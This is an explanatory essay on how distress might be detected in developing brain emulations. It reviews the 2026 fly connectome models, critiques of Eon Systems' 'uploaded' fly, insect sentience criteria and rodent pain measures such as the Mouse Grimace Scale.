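# Detecting distress in emulated animals and humans during development

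## Distress in a brain emulation and how it could be observed

A whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail. Its builders usually connect it to a virtual body in simulated surroundings, which supplies its sensory input and carries out its movements. The nervous systems that researchers have simulated most completely so far are those of worms and flies. Emulating a human brain, the "uploading" of popular speculation, would probably come after a long series of animal emulations. Any emulation will work badly for much of its development. If it can feel anything, some of what it feels during that time may be unpleasant, and it may have no working means of showing this, so its builders would need a way to notice.

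*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original for the same inputs by any means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

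A program that copies outputs may produce a scream because screams occur in its data, so the scream is poor evidence of distress. In an accurate emulation, the scream would have the same causes as in the animal. But a model can qualify as an emulation even if its fidelity, meaning how accurately it copies the brain, is low.

### From scan to debugging

To build an emulation, researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal, because they will later need to know how the cells fire as well as how they connect. They then preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each one. This process, called the scan, destroys the brain. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and human proofreaders correct the tracing. The result is a wiring map, or connectome, which shows which neurons connect and how many synapses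 (the junctions between them) each connection has.

A wiring map does not show how strongly or quickly the cells act on one another. Each model neuron is an equation with adjustable numbers, and parameter fitting means changing those numbers until the output resembles the recordings. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, counts at least hundreds of such numbers for one neuron with a few synapses, and often millions in detailed models, and considers the shortage of data for setting them a worse obstacle than computing power. In the first runs after fitting, the builders connect the network to its virtual body and compare it with recordings they had held back and with the original's behaviour. When they find a mismatch, they look for a missing detail or a bad assumption and run the network again. Distress is a concern before the first official run, because fitting may itself involve running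 the model many times.

### The state of the field in late 2026

Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals, chiefly the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and a similar human volume in which proofreaders had finished 104 of about 16,000 cells. They also rated published brain models on ten dimensions and found that none scored highly on all ten.

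The size of a simulation is a poor guide to progress. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, the model ran at 1/120th of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The researchers had extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan too coarse to show individual cells, and had given each neuron a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real neuron has. The simulation was a test of computing capacity and should not be mistaken for a copy of a person.

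The newest work is on flies. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) and *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) both describe running the wiring of a fly's whole central nervous system inside a simulated body. Plans for humans are at a much earlier stage. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a project whose scientists expect to spend five years collecting the data to train their model, and doubts remain about its feasibility and use.

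### What a monitor looks for

Distress, or suffering, is unpleasant experience, such as pain, fear or low mood. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, so distress has negative valence. Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, and it can happen without felt pain. A person with a severed spinal cord may pull a foot away from a pinprick without feeling it, because the reflex runs through the cord below the injury. An emulation could likewise have working nociception without feeling pain, or suffer without any nociception.

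Since nobody can observe an experience directly, a monitor depends on distress indicators, observable signs that count as evidence of distress. They reach the monitor through three channels:

- the behaviour of the virtual body, such as flinching, fleeing or refusing food;
- internal activity, meaning the firing of the model's neurons and the state of its synapses;
- report, the emulation's own account of how it feels, which only a human emulation with working language could give.

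A monitor can miss distress or raise a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of cases with distress that an indicator flags, and specificity is the share of cases without distress that it leaves unflagged. The chance that an alarm is real depends on both figures and on how common distress is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 runs in 1,000 involve distress and that an indicator has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent each. It catches 18 of the 20 but also flags 98 of the 980 runs without distress. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, about 16 per cent, are therefore real, and builders who get that many false alarms will be tempted to ignore all of them.

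Measuring sensitivity requires cases already known to involve distress, and no emulation is known to be in distress. The figures therefore have to come from living animals and people, and whoever monitors an emulation has to judge whether those figures still hold in software.

### Full access to the variables

The monitor of an emulation can inspect every variable at every step, which is far more access than anyone has to an animal's brain. The builder can also save the state, change one thing and run the same second again. No experimenter has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best coverage at roughly 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish, half the neurons in the worm and about one per cent in the mouse, all with serious limits on speed or duration.

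Knowing the value of a variable in an emulation is not enough to know what it means for the subject. Minnick and colleagues use "valence" for the balance in their fly model between output neurons that drive approach to an odour and those that drive avoidance. It was 1.41 before they trained the fly with a punishment signal and −0.33 afterwards, when the fly turned away from the odour. They had reason to choose the name, because in living flies these neurons encode whether an odour attracts or repels. But the quantity is a comparison of spike counts, and it does not show whether the emulated fly minds the smell or experiences anything at all.

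### How unfinished emulations go wrong

A malfunction is any difference between how an unfinished emulation works and how the original brain works, whatever the cause. The two fly models include documented examples of the usual kinds.

Wiring maps miss some synapses and include false ones. In the map that Minnick and colleagues used, a Kenyon cell (a neuron in the fly's centre for learning about smells) has 36.6 outgoing links on average, compared with about 200 in an earlier scan. The same map has 156,311 connections from a neuron to itself, which account for 4 per cent of all synapses. The map's makers expect most of these connections to be errors.

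The balance between excitation and inhibition can fail in an emulation. In a living fly, 5 to 10 per cent of Kenyon cells respond to an odour. In the first version of the model built from the map, 68 per cent responded to each of two test odours, and once activity began, about as many kept firing without any odour. The main cause was a class of excitatory synapse that the model included at full strength. The model also treated a neuron that inhibits Kenyon cells in the living fly as excitatory, because an automatic prediction had misidentified its neurotransmitter. Muñoz Arias found the same problem in a network where about 7,900 neurons sustained their own activity until two edits stopped them. In an emulated mammal, such runaway activity might amount to a seizure.

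Most models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that alter how whole circuits respond. To punish their fly, Minnick and colleagues had to impose the teaching signal from outside, whereas in a living fly dopamine neurons deliver it. The gap would matter more in a mammal, whose brain releases its own opioids to dull pain. An emulation that included the pain pathways but left out the opioids could be worse off than the animal it copied.

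An emulation may also be unable to learn. A mouse that avoids the corner where it received a shock gives some evidence that the shock mattered to it. An emulation whose synapses never change will go back to the corner however bad the shock was. Faulty learning causes the opposite error. Minnick and colleagues delivered the punishment signal to their uncorrected model with no odour present, and afterwards none of 20 flies reached the odour's source. Because the Kenyon cells fired constantly, the model had learned to avoid a smell that nobody had paired with anything bad.

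Finally, a computer advances a model in small steps of time, and if the steps are too long, the results deviate from what the equations imply. These errors are called timestep artefacts. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, Muñoz Arias saw the simulated body drift sideways with one type of motor, and traced the drift to numerical error. A monitor could easily mistake a twitch or lurch with the same cause for a reaction to something.

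These faults add noise and also change the relation between a sign and the state it is supposed to indicate, so an indicator's reliability in healthy animals may not predict its reliability in an emulation. For example, stillness in a mouse can be a sign of fear or of rest, but in Muñoz Arias's fly it is a sign of neither, because the network never held the body upright.

### Sandberg's principle

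*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) gives the standard reason for monitoring an emulation for distress even though it may be incapable of feeling any. It proposes the principle of assuming the most, under which builders should suppose that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. For example, they should treat an emulated rat as they should treat a living one.

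Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that he expected no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, so he preferred to be "better safe than sorry". He suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. Leaving out the pain systems makes the emulation less faithful and does not prevent fear or low mood. Researchers who keep them in take on the ordinary duties of an animal laboratory, which are to watch for suffering, relieve it and stop when relief fails. All of these duties require some form of monitoring.

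Early emulations will be unfinished, which strengthens the case for monitoring them. Sandberg expects flawed scans to produce brain-damaged emulations that their makers would have a duty to look after. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) reviews a related worry, raised by several philosophers, that engineering errors might cause suffering on a huge scale and researchers would do nothing to stop it because they couldn't tell it was happening. One of these philosophers, Thomas Metzinger, would ban research on artificial consciousness. Monitoring is a milder response that, if it works, would let researchers detect the suffering.

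However, the principle that emulations deserve the same treatment as the animal applies only "absent countervailing evidence", according to a passage quoted in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. When the reporter asked what such evidence would be, Sandberg named internal electrical activity unlike the real animal's. He added that the equivalent of an epileptic seizure would also suggest that there was no consciousness, but that this was closer to something worrying. A bad malfunction therefore gives builders a reason to doubt that the emulation is conscious, but if it is conscious, it may be in severe distress, so it would be rash to stop monitoring it because of that doubt.

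The principle also does not quite assume the most. It uses the original animal as its standard, and today's laboratory rules give flies little protection. A malfunctioning emulation might also enter states that never occur in healthy animals. Sandberg himself allowed that software could experience "something even worse than suffering".

### Whether software can feel

All of this assumes that an emulation might have experiences, which many people deny. Functionalists hold that a state is a pain because of its role in the system, meaning what causes it and how it affects other states and behaviour. If that is right, software with the same causal organisation as a brain has the same pains, whatever hardware it runs on. Sandberg counts functionalism among the assumptions that emulation depends on, and sees emulation partly as a way to test those assumptions.

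The opposing view is that consciousness depends on biology. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, links feeling to how a living body regulates itself to stay alive. A virtual body has no metabolism to maintain, so on this view even a faithful emulation would probably feel nothing. Eric Mandelbaum, whose objections Chomanski summarises, suggests more narrowly that consciousness may depend on the exchange of information between electrical and chemical formats in real neurons. If so, an emulation would have to copy the brain in much finer detail than proponents of emulation suppose. *Biostasis*, a 2024 review of research on preserving people for possible revival, describes an intermediate view that the hardware itself might need to reproduce the brain's causal interactions, which brain-like "neuromorphic" chips might do.

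Sandberg hopes that a human emulation could help here, since one could ask it whether it was conscious and in pain. Its answer would be useful but could hardly settle the question. A faithful copy of a person would say yes on either theory, because it would copy the processes that make the person say yes. Behaviour and internal activity are inconclusive for the same reason. An indicator can show only that an emulation is probably in distress now if it is able to feel. That is enough to act on for someone who accepts Sandberg's principle.

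## The virtual fruit flies of 2026

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's video shows a simulated fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean itself, and then eating. In September, after the release of a more complete wiring map, hobbyists began running fly nervous systems inside video games, and some onlookers worried that people were torturing the flies. These cases are useful to anyone monitoring an emulation because the builders have explained what produces the movements, and it is mostly not the brain.

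### A brain of identical neurons

The brain in Eon's fly is older than the video. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the wiring map of an adult fly's central brain into a running network of 127,400 neurons. They made every neuron the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, one of the simplest models that still produces spikes. Each unit has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down, and it drifts back to rest when they stop. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the unit fires, returns to rest and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. Two equations cover everything between spikes:

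dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the voltage, v_rest its resting value and g the input that the neuron is receiving. When a neuron fires, g in each neuron downstream jumps by the weight of the connection:

weight = number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 mV

The wiring map supplies the number of synapses. The sign is +1 if the firing neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, according to software that predicts each neuron's neurotransmitter. The last figure is the same for the whole brain and is the only number the researchers adjusted. They set it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. With these values, one spike through a connection of 100 synapses raises the voltage by about 4.3 millivolts, short of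 the 7 needed to fire, but a second spike ten milliseconds later takes it past that threshold.

The model works surprisingly well for something so crude. Sugar signals activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled connection weights. Of 164 predictions that the researchers could check against living flies, 91 per cent were correct. Andregg's claim of "91% behavior accuracy" for Eon's fly probably comes from this figure, but the predictions are mostly about which neurons respond to a taste or make the proboscis extend, so the figure does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces.

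Easy cases also raise the figure. In the largest batch, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time in living flies and checked whether the proboscis moved. It moved for fourteen types. The model had correctly predicted ten of these and wrongly predicted movement for one other type, giving a sensitivity of 71 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. Predicting "no movement" every time would have been right in 87 per cent of cases. Without this batch, the model's overall accuracy falls to 84 per cent.

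Shiu and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no hormones or internal states such as hunger, and that it treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory cells. It also has no background activity, so the network is silent unless someone stimulates it, and inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. If part of a living fly's brain registered something bad by firing less than usual, this model could not reproduce that.

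### Eon's loop between brain and body

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company joined this network to NeuroMechFly, an academic model of a fly's body with 87 joints. The program repeats four steps, exchanging signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
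2. The Shiu model works out which other neurons fire as a result.
3. The software reads a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and converts their firing into instructions such as "forward", "turn" or "groom".
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

A living fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. It also has a nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn the brain's commands into leg movements, according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Eon's fly has no nerve cord, so controllers in its body model, trained to imitate how real flies move, turn the commands into leg movements instead. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects speed or turning, and they compare these neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals.

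### The September flies

The map released on 3 September filled one of these gaps. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a male fly's nervous system, including the nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Anyone could download the map, and within days people had connected it to games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes several of these projects. In software engineer Alex Wormuth's version of the shooting game Doom, each frame stimulates sensory neurons and the program translates neural activity into game controls. In Jessica Paquette's version of Super Mario 64, Mario jumps about and repeatedly bumps into walls. Another user ran all 166,700 neurons of the map in Minecraft, where their activity moves a fly.

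In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the source code of these demonstrations and found that most did not complete the path from sensation to movement. The fly that appears to play Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had trained so heavily on a single track that it could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Other projects add a flexible learning program to the wiring map, and that program could probably do the task without the map.

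### The worry about torture

Some people found this disturbing. IFLScience's *YouTuber Uploads Digital Copy Of A Fly's Brain Into Minecraft* (2026) compared the Minecraft fly to the plots of Black Mirror, a television series about technology going wrong, and joked that there were worse games to be trapped in. Mineault mentions a Reddit user who suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly, and replies flatly that "virtual fly brains are not conscious".

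Eon had taken a different position in March. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Andregg called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and wrote, "We don't know what its experience is". He said Eon took the possibility of experience seriously and was working on "a rich environment, not just a test box". When a reporter for The Verge pressed him, in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), he said his group thought the fly was "conscious in a limited sense" because it could smell, see and taste. This is a weak reason, because for this fly, tasting means that software switches on the taste neurons, and Eon's technical post calls the visual activity somewhat "decorative" since it hardly affects what the fly does.

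Mineault's technical points also do not settle whether the simulated network feels anything while it runs, because they show only that the wiring map contributes little to most of the game playing. A better reason for doubt is the exception in Sandberg's principle, which counts internal activity unlike the real animal's as evidence against consciousness. (Sandberg is an adviser to Eon.) Unlike any living brain, the Shiu model is inactive until somebody stimulates it, and a weak sugar signal activates only 45 of its 127,400 neurons. Mineault is probably right about these flies, but nobody can justifiably be as certain as he sounds.

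Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who works on animal sentience, objected to Eon's vocabulary. "I don't think we should ever say 'uploaded animal,'" he told The Verge, because the aim is to emulate only the animal's brain. The distinction matters for welfare because much of what can go badly for a fly, such as hunger or a torn wing, happens to its body, and Eon's fly has no equivalent.

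The designer and blogger Matt Webb was uneasy for another reason. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026), he considers the simulated fly unlikely to be sentient and would not stop the experiments, but he objects to the lack of respect, because the wiring comes from something that was alive. He asks what people will do when the next map comes from a cat or a human baby. His argument, which does not depend on what the fly feels, is that the habits people form in easy cases may persist in harder ones.

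### How a body model hides a faulty brain

The most thorough criticism of Eon came from a group that wants brain emulation to succeed. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body model hides flaws in the brain model. Because the body model can already balance, walk and groom, it will turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a tidy step. The foundation says that a random number generator, or a model of some other animal's brain, could produce fly-like movements if it drove the same body. It calls this the "puppet effect", in which the brain model only starts the body's routines but viewers credit it with producing them.

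The foundation thinks the fly's surroundings make the problem worse. Eon's fly meets one task at a time: dust, then a trail to follow, then food. If only one action makes sense at each point, nobody can tell whether the brain model or the set-up is determining what the fly does. Scoring the fly by whether it reaches the food has a similar weakness, since a good autopilot would also reach it. The foundation would judge an emulation by whether its internal activity matches the living brain's.

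The video shows a glowing brain beside the walking fly. According to the foundation, the lights come from a separate model of the visual system, while the Shiu model controls the body. Someone monitoring the fly who saw it stop and checked the display for the cause would be looking at the wrong network.

An experiment soon gave the criticism some support. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington connected a simulated brain of a worm, which has only about 300 neurons and no legs, to a fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and the body walked. Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia research campus in Virginia, said that any random network connected to the body the way Eon did it might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, the first author of the brain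 model and now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that Eon's result was not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

The criticism is probably stronger for how the fly walks than for when it eats. Its manner of walking comes from the body model and is no evidence about the brain. But in Shiu and colleagues' own test, a shuffled network almost never passed the sugar signal on to MN9, so the real wiring probably does something in Eon's fly that random wiring would not. Still, Preserving Hope notes that a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video, and Eon has published no comparison that would distinguish the two.

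### Following a threat through the model

A monitor trying to find out whether Eon's fly can be hurt or frightened couldn't do so by burning its leg, because injury signals from a living fly's legs enter the nervous system through the nerve cord, which Eon's model lacks. The monitor could instead present a visual threat, since flies take off when a dark shape grows rapidly in their field of view, as an approaching predator would. The visual model computes how the fly's visual neurons would respond to such a shape, and Eon's software copies that activity into the Shiu network, where it excites descending neurons that trigger escape in living flies. Eon confirmed this excitation in the brain model alone.

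After that nothing happens, because Eon has not yet given the body an escape behavior. A fly that was eating would keep eating while its escape neurons fired, and it would look content to someone watching the body.

Some hobby versions do include an escape. When the giant fibre, a descending neuron that triggers take-off, fires fast enough, it starts a flight routine written by the programmer. The routine makes the fly shoot away in what looks like panic, but a single firing rate sets it off. Runaway activity of the kind Muñoz Arias found could raise that rate with no threat present. Eon's fly cannot struggle at all, because its body has no routine for it. If a seizure spread through the brain model, the viewer would see some mixture of walking, turning, grooming and feeding.

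Refusing food is no more reliable as a sign. Bitter taste is the closest thing to a harmful stimulus in Shiu and colleagues' experiments. In the model, as in living flies, it stops the proboscis from extending towards sugar. That result depends on assuming that the neurotransmitter glutamate inhibits other neurons. When the researchers assumed that it excites them, bitterness no longer had this effect. Wrongly treating a neurotransmitter as excitatory could therefore make an emulated fly accept food it would otherwise reject, and a different fault could make it refuse all food.

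A monitor also can't conclude from a fly's stillness that it isn't in distress. The network is silent by default, so a motionless fly may be receiving no input, or its descending neurons may have failed. Models with a nerve cord rely less on the body's routines, so they hide less of the network's activity. But faults in these models also show up as odd movement, as in Muñoz Arias's fly, which could not stand.

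Verbal reports from an emulation can also be scripted. In *Chat with a Fruit Fly Brain*, a hobby project by the GitHub user lixiang1076, people type a stimulus and the program describes the fly's response in words. After a sweet taste, with MN9 firing at 60 to 80 spikes a second, it prints a line in Chinese saying roughly that the fly is eating and seems to be enjoying it, but the part about enjoyment was supplied by the programmer.

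### Living flies and the eight criteria

The evidence on living flies is much better. In 2021 Birch and colleagues reviewed the evidence of sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government, and set out eight criteria for judging it, four about the nervous system and its chemistry and four about behaviour. No single criterion proves that an animal feels pain, but the more it meets, the stronger the case. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues applied the criteria to insects in *Can insects feel pain?* (2022). They found that adult flies and mosquitoes met six of the eight, which counts as strong evidence in this scheme. Crabs had met five, and British law now recognises them as sentient. Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, and where insects did not pass, the research was mostly missing or inconclusive.

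The models of 2026 are a long way from being able to take the same test:

| Criterion | Could anyone test the 2026 models on it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The animal has receptors for harmful stimuli | Only as wiring; the programmer decides what makes them fire |
| 2. Its brain has regions that combine information from different senses | Yes, by inspecting the wiring map |
| 3. Pathways connect the receptors to those regions | Yes, if the map includes the nerve cord |
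| 4. Painkillers or the body's own chemicals change its response to harm | No; the Shiu model includes neither |
| 5. It weighs harm against reward | Barely; bitter and sweet tastes compete, but at fixed strengths and without hunger |
| 6. It protects an injury in a flexible way, for example by guarding or rubbing it | No; Eon's fly cannot have an injury, and its grooming is a routine |
| 7. It learns to link harm with something neutral, or learns new ways to avoid harm | Not in Eon's fly; yes where builders have added learning |
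| 8. It seeks out a painkiller when injured | No; this needs an injury, a drug and learning |

The models do best on the first three criteria, which are about anatomy. This shows a problem with applying the list to emulations, because an accurate copy of a fly's wiring would meet those criteria even if nobody ever ran it. It is reasonable to give anatomy some weight in an animal, where it belongs to a working brain, but in software it shows only that the wiring was copied accurately.

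The behavioural criteria are harder to meet by copying. Living flies will cross an electrified surface to reach a smell they have learned to associate with alcohol. The shock deters them, but a large enough reward outweighs it, which would not happen if avoiding the shock were only a reflex. Eon's fly could not make this trade-off, because it has no wants that vary and its synapses are fixed, so it cannot learn to avoid things.

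A few of the fly models can learn, but their builders supply the punishment signal directly. In lixiang1076's project, an "electric shock" command makes dopamine neurons that signal punishment fire, and the fly afterwards avoids whatever stimulus came before. In Wormuth's Doom, damage to the player directly stimulates two such neurons. Minnick and colleagues also imposed their punishment signal from outside. In each case the signal skips the path from an injury to the neurons that teach avoidance, so a fly with no injury receptors would learn just as well. For a virtual fly's avoidance to resemble the evidence from living flies, a builder would have to apply the harm at the surface of the virtual body and let the fly's own wiring carry the signal to the dopamine neurons.

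## Rodent pain tests and the emulated mouse

Researchers have much better pain tests for mice than for flies, and people monitoring an emulated mouse will probably start with those tests. Some rely on a reflex or facial expression, and others on what the animal chooses to do. All of them depend on a working body and a mostly working brain, which an unfinished emulation may not have.

### The Mouse Grimace Scale

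Jeffrey Mogil's laboratory at McGill University in Montreal published the Mouse Grimace Scale in 2010. It resembles the scales that doctors use for infants, who cannot describe their pain. A scorer looks at a photograph of the mouse's head and rates five features:

- orbital tightening, in which the eye narrows or squeezes shut;
- nose bulge, a rounding of the skin on the bridge of the nose;
- cheek bulge, a rounding of the muscle between the eye and the whiskers;
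- ear position, in which the ears pull apart and back;
- whisker change, in which the whiskers lie back against the face, stand forward or clump together.

Each feature scores 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is moderate or the scorer is unsure, and 2 if it is severe. Most researchers average the five scores. A mouse with its eyes squeezed shut, a moderate nose bulge, ears moderately back and no other signs would score (2 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.8.

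To develop the scale, the McGill team injected mice in the abdomen with dilute acetic acid, which makes them writhe, and compared photographs taken before and after. Seven students who did not know which were which judged "pain" or "no pain" correctly 72 per cent of the time on average. A scorer with a year's experience was right 81 per cent of the time, and better cameras later raised accuracy above 97 per cent. The scorers missed pain more often than they raised false alarms. Their scores agreed well, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). But the team had picked the "pain" photographs from moments when the mouse was visibly writhing, so these were probably easier cases than those a monitor would have to classify.

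Experiments that varied the pain gave better evidence that the face reflects it. Mice grimaced more when given higher doses of a drug that inflames the bladder. Morphine reduced the grimacing, and the higher of two doses reduced it more. Morphine did not change the faces of mice without inflammation, so it was not simply relaxing their facial muscles.

The team also damaged the front of the insula in some mice, a region that in people is active when pain has a strong emotional component. This weakened the grimace but left the writhing unchanged. Some people with insula damage can still detect pain but hardly mind it, so the grimace may follow the unpleasantness of pain more closely than writhing does. The result is only suggestive, because the damage was in the right place in just four mice, and damage to two other regions linked to the unpleasantness of pain did not change the grimace.

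### How long the face shows pain

The scale is least reliable for very short and very long pains. In the McGill experiments, procedures that hurt for between ten minutes and four hours were the most likely to produce a grimace. A quick burst of heat on the tail did not produce one, and neither did nerve injuries, which cause lasting pain in people. The team concluded that the scale was suitable only for acute pain.

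Later work has partly overturned that conclusion. Whittaker, Liu and Barker (2021), in *Methods Used and Application of the Mouse Grimace Scale in Biomedical Research*, reviewed 48 studies and found raised grimace scores up to a month after an injury, with the clearest evidence for nerve pain. Alnoud, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Spontaneous Pain in a Monosodium Iodoacetate-Induced Mouse Model of Osteoarthritis*, gave mice an arthritic knee and found higher scores than in controls on every day they checked, up to day 14. But a 2026 review, *Behavioral assessment of pain in rodents*, reports that after surgery or inflammation the facial changes often disappear within about 48 hours, before the pain does. A grimace in a mouse that has been ill for a week is therefore still informative, but a normal face is weak evidence that the pain has gone.

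### Automatic scoring

Scoring photographs by hand is slow, so several groups have trained software to do it. *Development of PainFace software to simplify, standardize, and scale up mouse grimace* (McCoy, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that scores four of the features, leaving out the cheek, up to once per second from ordinary video. The program can therefore measure how long a mouse grimaces as well as how strongly. Mice that had abdominal surgery spent seven times as long in a "high grimace" state as mice that had a sham operation. An earlier account, *Development and validation of PainFace* (McCoy, Park and colleagues, 2022), drew on more than 70,000 images and reported that the painkiller carprofen shortened the time in that state.

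Sturman, Schmutz and colleagues (2026), in *GrimACE*, built a standard dark box with cameras so that every laboratory would film its mice in the same way. They tested it on mice recovering from brain surgery. In the first test, all the mice looked normal to staff who checked them by eye, and scored 0 on every measure of the usual checklist, but the software measured raised grimace scores four hours after surgery.

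The software's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the human expert who trained it. That is high, but it shows only how well the software copies the expert, not whether the expert was right about the pain. Two trainees taught by the same expert gave scores that differed markedly from the expert's and from each other's. Each of the three people scored consistently, and Sturman and colleagues think they could have trained the software to imitate any of them.

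The program was also trained only on images of male black mice that had received painkillers. Few of these images showed severe pain, so the program tends to underestimate it in some features. It might also respond to stitches, wet fur or a head implant, since nothing restricts it to the five features. The computer-drawn face of an emulated mouse would differ from the training images more than any of these would. It would be better to monitor the commands sent to the virtual facial muscles than the picture of the face.

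### What distorts the score in living mice

Healthy mice rarely score zero on a grimace scale. Miller and Leach (2015), in *The Mouse Grimace Scale*, scored four strains of mice that were in no pain and found that normal scores varied with strain and sex. Males of one strain and females of another scored above 2 out of 10, which earlier work had linked to pain after surgery in a third strain. Live scores were usually lower than scores from photographs, perhaps because a photograph can capture a mouse mid-blink. An emulation's score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, ideally from video of the mouse whose brain was scanned.

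Anaesthetics can also raise the score. Miller, Kitson and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of isoflurane anaesthesia and buprenorphine on the mouse grimace scale*, found that isoflurane, a common anaesthetic, raised it in one strain but not in another. *Impact of repeated anesthesia with ketamine and xylazine* reports a similar rise two and a half hours after a different anaesthetic, and suggests tense muscles or nausea as the cause. If the cause is nausea, the raised score is wrong as a sign of pain but correct as a sign of distress. The same may be true of picking mice up by the tail, which raised scores in one of the studies that Whittaker and colleagues reviewed. Mice dislike being picked up this way, although it probably does not hurt.

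*Mouse grimace scale*, guidance from the NC3Rs, a British centre for more humane animal research, limits scoring to awake animals because sleep narrows the eyes. This limit could be hard to apply to an emulation. Neuromodulators control sleep and waking in a living brain, and a model that omits them may have no clear difference between the two states.

Mice may also conceal pain, since a predator would notice a weak animal. If they do, an accurate emulation would copy the concealment. Concealment is hard to distinguish from a real reduction in pain. For example, Scientific American's *Male researchers stress out rodents* describes how Mogil's team injected an irritant into the ankles of mice and rats and found about 40 per cent less pain on the grimace scale when a man stayed in the room than when a woman did. (Science News' *You smell, and mice can tell* gives the figure as 35 per cent.)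 A T-shirt that a man had worn overnight had the same effect. The animals' stress hormones rose, and the researchers concluded that stress had temporarily suppressed the pain. If they were right, the grimaces accurately showed less pain, but the animals were also more afraid, and anyone who looked only at the score would have missed the fear and thought them better off.

Studies disagree on the details of the effect. According to McGill University's *The scent of a man* (2014), it fades if the man sits with the animals for a while before testing. In *Sex-specific stress and biobehavioral responses to human experimenters in rats*, it did not fade, and smell could not fully explain it. In *Remote automated delivery of mechanical stimuli coupled to brain recordings* (2025), mice tested by a man and a woman reacted more to the woman. An emulated mouse would not smell the experimenter unless its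 builders simulated the odour, but an empty or badly simulated world could easily stress it and affect its test results in a similar way.

### Reflexes and choices

Much pain research still measures reflexes. In the von Frey test, a researcher presses fibres of increasing stiffness against a mouse's paw until the mouse pulls it away. *Pain*, a 2023 article on pain behaviour and evolution, reports the criticism that this test measures a hypersensitive reflex, not pain. In mice with an inflamed paw, the McGill team found that the mild painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) cut the grimace score by more than half but made no detectable difference to the von Frey result.

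Withdrawal reflexes run through the spinal cord, so rats still pull a paw away from a pinch after surgeons have disconnected the forebrain, which includes the cortex and the amygdala. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren showed that such rats also still gape when they taste something bitter, so a grimace could be partly a reflex too. It is still better evidence than a withdrawn paw, especially given the insula result.

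Other experiments depend on how the animal evaluates its situation. In 2009 Tamara King and colleagues used a method called conditioned place preference to look for lasting pain in rats with a nerve injury. The rats received a painkiller in one chamber and an inactive injection in another that looked different. Later, with no drug, they could move freely between the two. Injured rats spent more time where they had received the painkiller. Uninjured rats had no such preference, so the injured rats were drawn to the chamber by pain relief and not by pleasure from the drug.

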